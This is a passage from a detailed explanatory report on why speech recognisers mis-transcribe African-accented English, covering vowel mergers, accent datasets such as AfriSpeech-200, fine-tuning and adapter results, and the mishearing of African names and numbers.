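Suppose a Nigerian office worker dictates "I want to leave now", using the same vowel for "leave" as for "live". As with the doctor's "fifteen" and "fifty", the recogniser multiplies each word's context score by its sound score. In this invented example, the context scores are 0.7 for "leave" and 0.3 for "live". A model trained on other accents gives sound scores of 0.2 for "leave" and 0.8 for "live", because the worker's vowel is close to the KIT vowel it learned for "live". A model that has learned the merger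 scores both words 0.5, because the vowel is equally likely in either.

| Model | Word | Context | Sound | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on other accents | leave | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 37% |
| Trained on other accents | live | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 63% |
| Knows the merger | leave | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 70% |
| Knows the merger | live | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 30% |

The first model writes "I want to live now", and the second correctly writes "I want to leave now". Both models start with the same probabilities for each word, so the second does better only because it doesn't count the speaker's vowel as evidence for "live".

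Stronger context can correct the first model's error. With these sound scores, it chooses "leave" whenever the context gives that word a probability above 0.8. If the worker says "I want to leave the office now", the context might give "leave" 0.95, and the model would then choose it, with a final probability of 83%. The risk of error is greatest in short commands and in sentences where both words make sense.

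Modern recognisers don't calculate the two factors separately, but Whisper does confuse such pairs when context doesn't help. *You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) tested it on 72 phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, each containing a word with a tense or lax partner that would fit equally well. Whisper got 21.4% of those words wrong, when the researchers had expected 5–10%. In about 71% of the errors, or roughly 15% of all the test words, it wrote the partner word. The voice was not imitating an African accent, so the experiment doesn't show how much more often the confusion happens to speakers with merged vowels.

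### Regular accents, not faults

English speakers everywhere have mergers. Many Americans say "cot" and "caught" alike, and "writer" and "rider" nearly alike, but this isn't treated as mispronunciation. Recognisers trained on American speech have had thousands of examples of these pairs and use context to choose between them, as the second model does with "leave" and "live". Simplifying consonant clusters is also widespread. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, point out that speakers of many varieties of English, including the standard, drop consonants from the ends of words.

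Nigerian pronunciation is regular in the same sense. Two-thirds of Josiah and Soneye's 100 students, who came from all over the country, pronounced "this year" the same way, whereas slips of the tongue would vary from person to person. Only two students pronounced it like the British lecturer used for comparison. Okpala and colleagues therefore treat such features as systematic parts of an established variety of English, and want teachers to correct only those that prevent understanding.

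This regularity matters to engineers as well as teachers, because a network can learn a regular pattern from enough examples, while random errors would be hard for any system to learn.

### Evidence linking sounds to errors

A speaker's first language can help predict which errors a recogniser makes, at least for a system from 2022. In *Language-specific Effects on Automatic Speech Recognition Errors for World Englishes*, Choe, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran 1,227 recordings of people reading the same short passage through Otter, a captioning service. They then used an American pronouncing dictionary to convert the wrong words into sounds. If Otter wrote "asked" for "ask", for example, they counted an extra "t".

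Transcripts had significantly more consonant cluster errors when the speaker's first language has no clusters. Voicing errors, such as "bag" transcribed as "back", were least common for speakers whose first language separates pairs like "b" and "p" as English does. Vowel errors occurred mostly where the first language makes fewer vowel distinctions than English. Vietnamese, for instance, lacks the tense/lax contrast between the vowels in "fleece" and "kit", and Otter transcribed one Vietnamese speaker's "thick slabs" as "techs lab".

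The study contains little about Africa. Amharic, from Ethiopia, is its only sub-Saharan language, and there are no speakers of Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Twi, Swahili or Zulu. It treats Arabic speakers as a single group, so results for North Africans can't be separated from those for Middle Easterners. Choe and colleagues classed Amharic among the languages without clusters and found that its speakers' vowel errors were concentrated among the high vowels, such as those in FLEECE, KIT, GOOSE and FOOT. But they put American speakers in the same category, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of an Ethiopian accent.

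Choe and colleagues inferred speakers' pronunciations from Otter's wrong words, but a wrong cluster in a transcript doesn't prove that the speaker simplified one. They also cite an earlier test in which Otter did worse with speakers of tonal languages such as Mandarin. This suggests, but doesn't show, that it would also do worse with speakers of other tonal languages, such as Yoruba or Twi.

The most direct attempt to link the features of an African variety of English to recognition failures comes from Cameroon. In *Voice assistant comprehension of Cameroonian English*, Azane had 15 speakers read 50 commands each to Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa, for a total of 2,250 attempts. The assistants carried out 56.8% of them correctly. "Text test results", in which every word ends in a consonant cluster, succeeded only 13.3% of the time. "Play straight eight" did even worse, and one common mishearing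 was "Play Street eat". This mishearing would be expected if the speaker used steady vowels in "straight" and "eight" and the system mistook them for the FLEECE vowel.

Azane also measured rhythm with an index of how much neighbouring vowels differ in length. The speakers averaged 46.7, compared with a typical American value of 65 to 70, and commands with more evenly timed syllables failed more often. In a regression covering several features, consonant clusters, rhythm and vowel quality each predicted failure, but intonation did not.

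These results are suggestive at best, because Azane tested no American or British speakers. "Play straight eight" is an unusual command, and a phone might also misrecognize it when an American says it. The cluster comparison has the same weakness, because it compares commands that contain clusters with different commands that don't.

Some of the figures are also impossible. Azane gives a failure rate of 67.3% for commands with final clusters and 43.6% for those without, so the overall rate should lie between them, but it is given as 43.2%. The success rate for "Play straight eight" is given as 10.7%, but 15 speakers and three assistants make 45 attempts, so four successes would be 8.9% and five would be 11.1%. The misheard sentences are useful examples, but the reported sizes of the effects are not reliable.

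By contrast, a smaller Nigerian study, *L2 Pronunciation Intelligibility in Google Voice-to-text Applications* (Gbadegesin and Adejobi, 2023), concluded that the developers of Google's recogniser had allowed for Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba accents. It tested 30 speakers of these languages, who each read five sentences. Five prepared sentences are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that an unfamiliar vowel doesn't always produce a wrong word.

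Larger benchmarks don't show which sounds cause the errors. Ashungafac and colleagues attribute the differences they found between African countries to pronunciation and rhythm. They may be right, but their error rates cover whole countries and can't be traced to particular sounds.

Mojarad and Tang's study has a better design for this purpose, although its speakers are African American. They took 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 people, identified where a speaker had actually reduced a final cluster, as in "tes" for "test", and checked the output of five recognisers. Reducing the cluster mainly made the system more likely to get that one word wrong. It had little effect on the error rate of the whole utterance, and that effect was statistically significant for only one system. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", had a larger effect. Larger or better-trained versions of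 a system made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each feature did not consistently shrink.

This is a reason to be cautious about long lists of accent features, since a feature can be common and easy to notice but account for few of the errors. It doesn't show how many errors cluster reduction causes for Nigerian speakers. Mojarad and Tang also cite research on Dutch and Mandarin in which pronunciation explained only a fraction of the difference between groups of speakers, and research on the English of Newcastle, in northern England, in which it explained most of the errors.

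*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) examined transcripts of 13 men with non-standard British accents and found that about 10% of the words were wrong. Most of the substituted words sounded like what the man had said, but most also changed the meaning. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) traced many of the errors in recognising one Bradford man's speech to his accent, including his pronunciation of diphthongs as single vowels. Nigerians and Ghanaians do this too, though not necessarily with the same vowels.

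Diphthongs may be difficult for recognisers whatever the speaker's accent. When Chen and colleagues scored their best American English system by features of sound, its error rate was about 45% on diphthongs, compared with 11% to 18% on the main types of consonant. The same scoring could show which sounds recognisers get wrong in Nigerian or Kenyan English.

### Why one "African accent" setting would not work

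Phone makers let users choose a regional English. In March 2024 Siri offered nine, and the only African one was South African. In *Assessing Smartphone Speech Recognition Across Diverse English Accents*, Soria, Nodari and Calamai (2025) tested each setting on an iPhone with recordings of 22 people reading a 74-word passage. The two Nigerian readers had an average word error rate of 12.85% with the South African setting, 9.72% with the American one and 7.68% with the British one.

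The gap between the South African and British settings is only about four words per reading, and with two speakers it could reflect their individual voices. Oddly, the two speakers of standard British English had a much higher error rate, 16.92%, with the British setting. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a Nigerian should choose the nearest African setting.

Vowels differ between African accents. A word that sounds like "bed" may be "bird" when a Ghanaian says it and "bad" when a white South African does, so a setting that adjusted for one accent would make errors with the other.

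Settings for single countries would have the same problem. Some South Africans pronounce "leave" and "live" the same way and others don't, and some Black South Africans who went to formerly white schools sound much like their white classmates. In Nigeria, Josiah and Soneye's 100 students pronounced "fiscal year" in nine different ways, and only 35 students used the most common one. Two-thirds of the same students said "in case" with an "ng" sound before the "c", an example of assimilation, in which a sound becomes more like its neighbour. Yet Otuyemi and Akinmusayo (2025), in *Phonological Description of the Spoken English Forms of Educated Ikale and Ondo Speakers*, found no assimilation among educated people from two communities in the south-west.

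Amoniyan's speakers all had Yoruba as their first language, but the KIT and FLEECE vowels were closer together for those from the north than for those from the west.

A setting that applied the merger to every African speaker would also create new errors. Suppose a Hausa speaker who pronounces the two vowels differently says "I want to live now". The model that accounts for the merger ignores the vowel, relies on context and writes "leave" with a probability of 70%. The model trained on other accents uses the vowel and correctly writes "live".

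A better system would use the rest of the recording to determine whether the speaker separates the two vowels. Whisper's encoder already takes the surrounding sound into account, so a similar network could in principle learn to do this if its training recordings included enough speakers of both kinds.

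## Scarce African speech data and what happens when more is added

A recogniser could learn to detect whether a speaker pronounces "leave" and "live" differently, but only from recordings of many speakers of both kinds. Public collections hold very little African-accented English, and researchers often blame this scarcity for the accuracy gap. Developers can test this explanation by training recognisers on more African speech and measuring whether accuracy improves.

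### Why a rare accent counts for little

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average error over all the training recordings. Suppose 99% of the recordings come from American and British speakers and have an error rate of 5%, while the 1% from African speakers have an error rate of 30%. The average error rate is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 30% = 5.25%.

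Suppose an adjustment made the system rely less on the vowels of "leave" and "live", lowering the error rate for African speakers to 20% but raising everyone else's to 5.2%. The new average would be 0.99 × 5.2 + 0.01 × 20 = 5.35%. Because this average is worse, training would tend not to adopt the adjustment, even though it would spare African speakers ten errors per hundred words and add only one error per five hundred words for everyone else. If African speakers supplied 5% of the recordings, the same adjustment would lower the average from 6.25% to 5.94%, and training would tend to adopt it. The adjustment lowers the average once African speakers supply more than about 2% of the recordings.

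A large network can often learn to handle both groups, so training doesn't always have to favor one over the other. But learning the rare accent still improves the average only slightly. Cutting the African speakers' error rate from 30% to 5% would lower the average by 0.25 points, about as much as cutting the majority's rate from 5% to 4.75%. Real training scores the probability the network assigns to the correct text instead of counting wrong words, but each recording's influence on the average is diluted in the same way.

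### How much African-accented English there is

OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), the recordings came from the internet with transcripts of varying quality, and 117,000 hours were multilingual. By contrast, *AfriSpeech-200* (Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues, 2023) reports less than 10 hours of African English in Common Voice, the public collection of volunteers' recordings, less than 8 hours in one Nigerian collection, and less than 2 in another.

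The two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable, because Whisper's 680,000 hours of training data are private and OpenAI hasn't published how much of that speech is African-accented. A collection that size probably includes some Nigerian news broadcasts and Kenyan interviews. The public figures show how little African-accented speech was available to everyone else.

Common Voice has since grown to more than 19,000 hours in 290 languages, according to *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026). It has over 1,183 validated hours of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, according to *AfriVoices-KE* (2026). Most of the growth in open African-accented English speech data has come from projects involving Intron, the company behind Sahara. AfriSpeech-200 has 200.7 hours. Afro-TTS, a collection made for training synthetic voices, has 136 hours from 747 people, according to *State of NLP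 in Kenya* (2024). Intron's recordings of parliamentary debates, conversations, and lists of names and numbers add about 52 hours. The total is roughly 390 hours, possibly with some overlap, or 0.06% of what OpenAI used to train the first Whisper.

Companies hold more speech data than they release. AfriSpeech-200 was 7% of Intron's collection in 2023. If that share applies to hours, Intron already had about 2,900 hours of speech.

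### Why recordings are scarce

Money is one reason African speech data is scarce, although read speech requires only modest sums. Intron paid the people who recorded AfriSpeech-200 between $5 and $10 an hour, depending on the difficulty of the task and their clinical experience. If each hour of finished audio took five hours of work, the speakers earned $5,000 to $10,000 in total. Reviewers, software and management cost extra. A large technology company could easily afford to record hundreds of hours, but a university group in Accra might struggle to.

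Unscripted speech costs more than scripted speech because someone has to listen to it and type out every word. Awobade and colleagues paid annotators $10 to $50 an hour for the unscripted African-language recordings they added to AfriVox-v2. A second person checked 10–20% of each contributor's transcripts. When people read from a script, the transcript already exists, which helps explain why most open recordings of African English are of people reading aloud.

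Contributors also need a decent internet connection. Intron collected its recordings through a web application and stored them as uncompressed audio at 48,000 samples a second. An hour in that format takes up about 346 megabytes, which is a lot to send on a prepaid phone plan.

Collecting speech data also raises questions of consent and privacy. In ICTworks' *Voice Isn't Failing LMICs* (2026), a guest writer from the nonprofit CLEAR Global warns that a voice can identify its owner, which is dangerous in a conflict zone. Lin, Li Liang and colleagues write in *Pseudo2Real* (2025) that privacy rules can also prevent a developer from having recordings transcribed. For AfriSpeech-200, speakers signed terms of use and accepted a privacy policy.

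Whoever owns speech data decides who can use it. Intron released AfriSpeech-200 under a licence that forbids commercial use and kept the rest of its data. *Beyond WER* (2026) describes a system for speakers in different world regions, trained on a company's private production logs, which the researchers cannot release. Google funded WAXAL, a large collection of speech in African languages, but the African universities and organisations that led the recording kept full ownership and agreed to make the data openly accessible.

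### Large collections of African languages

The biggest recent projects collect African languages and leave out English, so they don't fill the gap in African-accented English. WAXAL has about 14,100 hours of speech for recognition in 19 languages, including Akan, Luganda and Shona. Participants described pictures in their native language, and local experts transcribed about 2,340 hours of the recordings. African Next Voices, which the Gates Foundation funds, already has more than 9,000 hours. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) gives the project's eventual target as tens of thousands of hours in up to twenty languages.

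These projects sort speech by language and mostly ignore accent. Diack and colleagues set out to record each WAXAL speaker's age, gender, language and recording environment, but not accent. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) explains that the collectors of the African Next Voices data in Bambara, a language of Mali, limited differences in accent to make training simpler. This is a sensible start for a language with few recordings, but it repeats on a small scale the lack of accent variety in English training data.

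The added recordings greatly improve recognition of the African languages themselves. Whisper-large-v3's average WER across WAXAL's 19 languages fell from 122.5% to 51.2% after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of recordings. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 1 to 400 hours of speech in 13 languages and found that the benefit of a given number of hours depended on the model. Some learned more from very small amounts, while another gained more as the hours increased.

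Training a recogniser on Kinyarwanda can ruin its performance on English, even though it might be expected to help with Rwandan English, since speakers carry sounds from one language into the other. In *Adapting Where It Matters* (2026), fine-tuning every weight of a model on Kinyarwanda raised its WER on English from 11.09% to 105.5%.

### How Intron built AfriSpeech-200

Olatunji and colleagues began the project by collecting sentences from Wikipedia, African news sites and medical literature. Much of this text mentioned few African people or places, so they also wrote 140 template sentences with help from clinicians, leaving gaps that they filled with African names and places. They reused each template 200 times, and the resulting sentences make up about 30% of the final collection.

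Contributors opened a web page and read a sentence aloud in their natural accent. They also pronounced the punctuation, saying "comma" or "full stop" as a doctor does when dictating. New contributors could record up to 200 clips before reviewers checked a sample. Those who passed became paid contributors, and reviewers kept sampling their work. Intron removed contributors from the project if more than 30% of their checked clips were poor.

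AfriSpeech-200 contains 67,577 clips from 2,463 speakers. CLEAR Global's writer complains that young, male, urban voices dominate most voice collections. That criticism only partly applies to AfriSpeech-200, since women recorded 57% of the clips, but people aged 19 to 25 recorded more than half.

Its coverage of Africa is uneven. Nigerians recorded about 67% of the clips. Ghana contributed 5.2 hours from 37 people, Rwanda 1.5 hours from nine, and Tanzania 11 minutes from two. Six of the speakers were in the United States and Turkey, which are counted among the 13 countries. There are no North African accents.

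The figure of 120 accents is also inflated. Speakers typed the names of their accents themselves, so "Zulu" and "isiZulu" count as two, as do "Setswana" and "Tswana", although each pair names one language. Eleven people gave their accent as "English". Some accents have only one speaker, and a system can't learn from one person which features belong to the accent and which to that person's voice.

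Since everyone read from a script, Olatunji and colleagues warn that a model trained on the collection may do worse on conversation.

### What fine-tuning on AfriSpeech-200 changed

Olatunji and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-medium and an English version of XLSR-53, an older model first trained on recordings in 53 languages. They trained each model separately on the general texts, the clinical texts and both. No speaker appeared in both the training and test recordings. The table shows the WER, in percent, on the test recordings and on LibriSpeech, the audiobook benchmark.

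| Model | Further training | General | Clinical | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | none | 27.6 | 39.2 | 16.6 |
| Whisper-medium | general | 18.6 | 52.5 | 35.1 |
| Whisper-medium | clinical | 46.4 | 26.6 | 56.8 |
| Whisper-medium | both | 19.2 | 24.2 | 41.8 |
| XLSR-53 | none | 50.6 | 65.0 | 10.0 |
| XLSR-53 | general | 23.6 | 46.8 | 25.3 |
| XLSR-53 | clinical | 42.4 | 30.8 | 41.5 |
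| XLSR-53 | both | 27.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 |

After training on recordings of both kinds of text, Whisper made 30% fewer errors on general speech and 38% fewer on clinical speech. XLSR-53's errors fell by about half on both. The 173 hours of training recordings had a large effect, though that is a tiny amount next to 680,000 hours. We would expect this if scarce data caused the errors.

The middle rows complicate this. When Whisper was trained only on clinical sentences, its error rate on general ones rose from 27.6% to 46.4%, even though the new recordings were full of African accents. This suggests that unfamiliar pronunciation isn't the whole problem, since African speech of either kind should then have helped with both, as it did for XLSR-53. Whisper already handled the accents much better than XLSR-53, so it had less to gain from more accented speech and more to lose from training only on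 medical sentences.

Some of the improvement may be unrelated to accent. The training taught both models to write a full stop when someone says "full stop", and to write numbers in the style of these transcripts. Olatunji and colleagues also don't mention splitting the 140 templates between training and test, so the test probably contained sentences that differed from training sentences only in the names. A fairer experiment would be to fine-tune a second copy of each model on the same sentences read by Americans and compare the two copies on African speakers.

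Writing style also makes the LibriSpeech column hard to interpret. Whisper-medium starts with an error rate of 16.6%, far above the 2% that Whisper-large-v3 scores elsewhere, probably because Olatunji and colleagues did less clean-up before counting errors. Part of the rise to 41.8% may therefore reflect a change in the style of the transcripts. But a rise of 25 points is too large to ignore, and a hospital with both Nigerian and British staff would want to know how much of it comes from worse recognition.

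### Which accents gained

Average results hide large differences between accents. These are the WERs, in percent, for Whisper before and after training on both kinds of text:

| Accent | Training clips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 14,233 | 32.7 | 21.8 |
| Igbo | 8,068 | 33.8 | 19.7 |
| Swahili | 5,484 | 19.2 | 18.1 |
| Hausa | 5,453 | 35.8 | 24.3 |
| Afrikaans | 1,911 | 14.2 | 21.1 |
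| Twi | 1,321 | 18.4 | 17.7 |
| Setswana | 1,275 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Kinyarwanda | 439 | 21.6 | 31.1 |
| Akan (Fante) | 230 | 41.8 | 19.7 |

Recognition of the three big Nigerian accents improved by 11 to 14 points. It barely changed for Swahili and Twi accents, and got worse for Afrikaans, Setswana and Kinyarwanda accents. This looks like the averaging problem again, with Nigerian speakers now in the majority. A model that minimises its average error on AfriSpeech-200 will mostly learn Nigerian English.

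The number of clips only partly explains which accents improved. Fante speakers gained the most in the table with only 230 clips, though their test had just 29. Afrikaans speakers lost seven points despite having 1,911. The starting error rate is a better guide. Every accent in the full comparison that began above 30% improved, while most of those that began near or below 20% changed little or got worse. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that Whisper's original training may already have included plenty of speech in the accents that lost accuracy.

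The test also included accents that had no clips in the training set. For the 20 largest of these, Whisper's average error rate fell from 43.6% to 23.2%, and the rate fell for all 20. For Eggon, an accent from central Nigeria, it fell from 25.4% to 12.2%. Developers therefore may not need recordings of every accent.

But these accents weren't as new to the model as the labels suggest. All 20 appear to be Nigerian, and the model had just trained on speech that was mostly Nigerian. One accent is labelled "Yoruba, hausa", and another is labelled "Bini", an alternative name for Edo, which was in the training set. The result is good evidence that training carries over between neighbouring accents, but it provides no evidence that recordings from Lagos help a speaker in Kampala.

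Two other studies suggest the same. *AccentFold* (2024) improved word error rate by 3.5% by choosing training accents close to a target African accent. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) fine-tuned Whisper separately on two collections of dialect speech from British public services. Each version did best on its own dialect but also beat ordinary Whisper on the other. The recordings all came from similar services, so the models may have adapted to the setting as well as the sounds.

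### Choosing the recordings that confuse the model

If recordings are expensive, it makes sense to choose the most useful ones. Dossou (2023), in *Advancing African-Accented English Speech Recognition*, proposed a way to pick them by the model's own uncertainty. It works as follows:

1. Split the AfriSpeech-200 training clips into a starting set of 30% and a pool of 70%, and fine-tune a model on the starting set.
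2. Transcribe each clip in the pool ten times, each time with a random part of the model's calculation switched off. This technique, called dropout, produces slightly different transcripts.
3. Calculate the WER of each of the ten transcripts. The standard deviation of those ten rates is the clip's uncertainty score.
4. Move the clips with the highest scores into the training set: 2,000 for general speech, 3,500 for clinical speech or 6,500 for both together.
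5. Fine-tune again and repeat, for three rounds in all, using no more than 60–65% of the clips.

If five of the ten transcripts have a WER of 10% and five have 50%, the mean is 30% and the standard deviation is 20 points, so the clip gets a high score. If all ten have a WER of 30%, the model makes just as many errors on average, but the standard deviation is zero, so the method does not select the clip.

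Selecting clips on which the model's transcriptions vary can miss the errors that an accent causes every time. If a model writes "live" for a Nigerian speaker's "leave" all ten times, its output is wrong but consistent, so the method has no basis for selecting the clip.

With XLSR-53, Dossou's method reached a word error rate of 10.1% on general speech, 24.6% on clinical speech and 12.7% on the two combined. He compares these with the 23.6%, 30.8% and 29.5% that Olatunji and colleagues got for models trained on all the clips. He reports that, averaged over four models, errors on general speech were 27% lower with about 45% less data.

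Choosing the clips at random worked nearly as well on general speech, with a WER of 11.1%. A random half of the data can't contain more information than the whole, so most of the improvement from 23.6% must come from something else, perhaps the repeated rounds of training. Selecting clips by uncertainty instead of at random prevented one error per hundred words on general speech, four on the mixture and 11 on clinical speech, so the choice of clips seems to matter most for difficult texts.

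The results also depended on the model. HuBERT did better with all the data than with the selected clips on two of the three tests. Its WER on general speech was 17.4% with all the data and 19.0% with the selected clips.

The main version of the method doesn't save any transcription, because step 3 needs a correct transcript for every clip in the pool. Dossou also tried a version without correct transcripts, which measures how much the ten transcripts differ from one another and trains on the one closest to the rest. Its WER on general speech was 10.6%, half a point worse. This is probably the more useful result for a developer with many recordings and little money for typists.

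### Training without correct transcripts

A model trained on its own transcripts can learn the mistakes in them. Lin and colleagues tried to subtract those mistakes. They split ten accents from AfriSpeech-200 into two groups of five and treated one group as if it had no transcripts.

For the group with transcripts, they fine-tuned one copy of Whisper on the correct text and another on machine-made text. The difference between the two copies' weights shows roughly how machine-made text distorts a model. They then fine-tuned a third copy on machine-made text for the other group and added the difference, scaled by a factor λ:

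corrected weights = weights from machine-made text (new accents) + λ × (weights from correct text − weights from machine-made text, both for the first group)

With Whisper's smallest version, the average WER fell from 89.3% to 57.7%. With a larger version, Whisper-small, it fell only from 47.2% to 45.0%, which is still far too high for dictation. Much of the smallest version's improvement came from accents with error rates above 100%, such as Ijaw, where the WER fell from 157.7% to 61.3%. The correction may therefore have mostly stopped that version from inserting extra words.

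### Synthetic accents

Another way to address the shortage is to generate accented speech with a computer. Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*, did this for Indian and Korean English. They used ten short recordings, about 36 seconds in all, to adapt a synthetic voice to one speaker. They then used a language model to rewrite the sounds of American sentences, for example changing the "w" in "will" to a "v".

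Training on 500 synthetic clips that imitated an Indian speaker lowered the word error rate (WER) for that speaker from 25.4% to 18.9%, while training on 500 real recordings lowered it to 12.2%. Synthetic clips helped most when there were almost no real recordings. With three real recordings, adding 500 synthetic clips reduced the WER for Indian English from 19.5% to 16.8%. With about eight or more, the model did better without the synthetic clips.

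Replacing sounds at random worked almost as well as imitating the accent. Halychanskyi and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from exposing the recogniser to varied pronunciation of any kind. This fits the "leave" and "live" example, in which the better model only had to give the vowel less weight.

*1000 African Voices* (Ogun, Owodunni and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that speaks English in 86 African accents with 1,000 different voices. It could produce as many training clips as a developer wants, but the Indian and Korean results suggest that these synthetic clips would be a poor substitute for even a few dozen real recordings.

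### Small adapters and the cost to other accents

Fine-tuning can damage what a model already does well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is to freeze the original weights and train a small addition, or adapter. The most popular kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a grid of weights W₀ untouched and adds the product of two much narrower grids, B and A:

W = W₀ + αBA

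α sets the strength of the addition. A 1,000 by 1,000 grid has a million weights, but B and A together have only 32,000 if each is 16 wide on its narrow side. Because training adjusts so few numbers, it can overwrite less of what the model knew. In the Kinyarwanda experiment, an adapter of this kind raised the English WER only from 11.09% to 12.93%, and the model learned Kinyarwanda almost as well as with full fine-tuning.

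In *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025) gave Whisper-small one adapter for each of six accents: Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average WER on these accents from 13.77% to 12.21% but raised it on LibriSpeech from 5.78% to 7.90%. Averaging the adapters instead gave a WER of 11.77% on the accents and left LibriSpeech almost unchanged, at 5.81% in the best configuration.

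Using only the adapter that matched the speaker's accent was worse than averaging all six. The best mixture gave the matching adapter half the weight and divided the other half among the rest. If the same holds for African accents, a blend of several African adapters would work better for a Ghanaian speaker than a Ghanaian adapter alone.

That remains a guess, because the experiment had only 24 speakers and none of its six accents was African. But it suggests that the training method caused the large losses on LibriSpeech in the AfriSpeech-200 experiments, and that developers can avoid most of them.

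### Sahara V2 and how much of the gap remains

Intron's Sahara V2 shows the largest improvement on African-accented English. It makes less than half as many errors on AfriSpeech-200 as Whisper-large-v3, and its WER on the clinical part is 15.24%. Ashungafac and colleagues describe the training material only as "diverse African English data" and don't say how much there was. Intron owns the rest of the collection that AfriSpeech-200 came from, so Sahara may well have trained on thousands of hours of speech from the same website, with similar sentences.

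Its lead over Whisper on AfriSpeech-200 is almost 15 points, more than the ten or so that Whisper probably loses because of accent alone. Part of the lead must therefore come from something else, such as familiarity with the names, medical terms and punctuation in these texts. In the unscripted dialogues, where such familiarity helps less, the lead shrinks to 1.5 points.

Olatunji and colleagues set out to learn whether a large collection of African speech could bring error rates below 10%, as on LibriSpeech. Their best model had an error rate of 18.6% on general texts, and Dossou's had 10.1%. Intron doesn't give a separate general-text figure for Sahara V2, but its overall and clinical scores imply a rate below 10%, though no model has come close to that on clinical texts.

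Results on political speech give a rough estimate of how much of the gap remains. Sahara V2's WER on the African parliamentary debates is 3.5 points higher than Whisper's on the European Parliament speeches, so about a third of Whisper's 10-point gap remains. With NVIDIA's Parakeet in place of Whisper, more than half of the gap remains. Both estimates use another system's score for the European speeches because Intron has published no results for Sahara on the standard benchmarks. Without those results, nobody outside the company can tell whether Sahara has become worse at understanding other accents.

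## Names, numbers, mixed languages and invented text

Part of Sahara V2's lead over Whisper probably comes from training on African names and other words that are rare in most transcripts. A recogniser can get a rare word wrong even when the speaker says it clearly, because the decoder chooses words partly by how likely they are. This reliance on likelihood also causes errors when speakers switch languages mid-sentence, and it can produce text when nobody is speaking.

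### How "Ifeadigo" became "Diego"

In *AfriNames*, Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues (2023) ran several recognisers on the sentence "Ifeadigo has been living at Kaduna with his wife Chiamaka Orajimetochukwu". Kaduna is a Nigerian city, and the personal names are Igbo. Microsoft's Azure returned only "if you're diego". Amazon's service turned "Ifeadigo" into "if you did good" and "Chiamaka" into "she america".

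Suppose the system gives "Ifeadigo" a sound score of 0.9 and "if you're Diego" only 0.01, so the name fits the recording 90 times better. If its word probabilities make "if you're Diego" 1,000 times as likely as the name, the relative combined scores are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the name and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for the wrong words. The system chooses the wrong words because they score about 11 times higher. With "leave" and "live", the system misread an ambiguous vowel, but here it makes an error even though the sound is clear.

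A modern decoder can spell a name it has never seen, because it builds long words from fragments. Whisper's large model wrote "ifeardigun" and "shiamaka", which are misspelled but recognizable. But after "If", an English decoder assigns a much higher probability to "you" than to the next fragment of an Igbo name.

Olatunji and colleagues suspect that the commercial services use a language model to re-rank candidate transcripts, and that this pushes African names down the list, but they couldn't inspect the services to check. Re-ranking can't be the whole explanation, because a version of wav2vec 2.0, an older recogniser that turns sound into letters without a language model, also did worse on African names. Its WER was 45.8% on sentences without names and 68.3% on sentences with African names. It had learned English spelling, which is a poor guide to Igbo, and produced spellings such as "fia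 digo" and "shi maca".

Whisper's large model had a word error rate of 18.7% on sentences without names and 41.2% on sentences with African names. African speakers read both kinds of sentence, all from AfriSpeech-200, so their accents alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

Further training on AfriSpeech-200 lowered Whisper-medium's WER on the African-name sentences from 48.8% to 10.8%. This was lower than the same model's 17.2% on sentences without names, probably because it had already learned the wording of the 140 templates reused in the name sentences. When the researchers counted wrong letters in the names alone, the error rate fell only from 91.3% to 70.4%. Both figures could be too high, because the software used to find the names in each transcript may have missed misspelled ones.

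### Names, commands and numbers in later systems

AfriSpeech-MultiBench has separate clips of African names, voice commands and numbers. The commands include requests such as "transfer $500 to my HSBC account". Ashungafac and colleagues report these WERs, in percent:

| System | Names | Commands | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 73.10 | 31.58 | 18.11 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 67.43 | 46.67 | 17.45 |
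| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.44 | 36.89 | 16.43 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 60.07 | 27.60 | 20.21 |
| Azure | 67.15 | 23.42 | 22.43 |
| Sahara, first version | 24.24 | 1.81 | 14.81 |
| Sahara V2 | 12.40 | 7.92 | 4.27 |

No system from outside Intron got its error rate on names below 60%. Numbers are easier because "seven" and "hundred" are common words everywhere. But context rarely shows which number is correct. After "transfer", "fifteen" and "fifty" are about equally plausible, so the recogniser has to rely on the sound, and an unfamiliar accent can cause more errors. Some errors may also come from the rules for converting number words to digits.

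Whisper's error rate is 55 percentage points higher on names than on numbers. Accent alone can't plausibly explain the gap, since the speakers in both sets are African. But the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of vocabulary from that of accent. The name clips average 2.5 seconds, compared with 7.6 for the clips of commands and numbers, so the names come with less context. The name clips also cover six accents rather than nine. One wrong letter makes a whole name count as an error, and many names have several accepted spellings. Speakers may also pronounce an Igbo or Yoruba name with the sounds and tones of that language, so the rarest words can also sound the least like American English.

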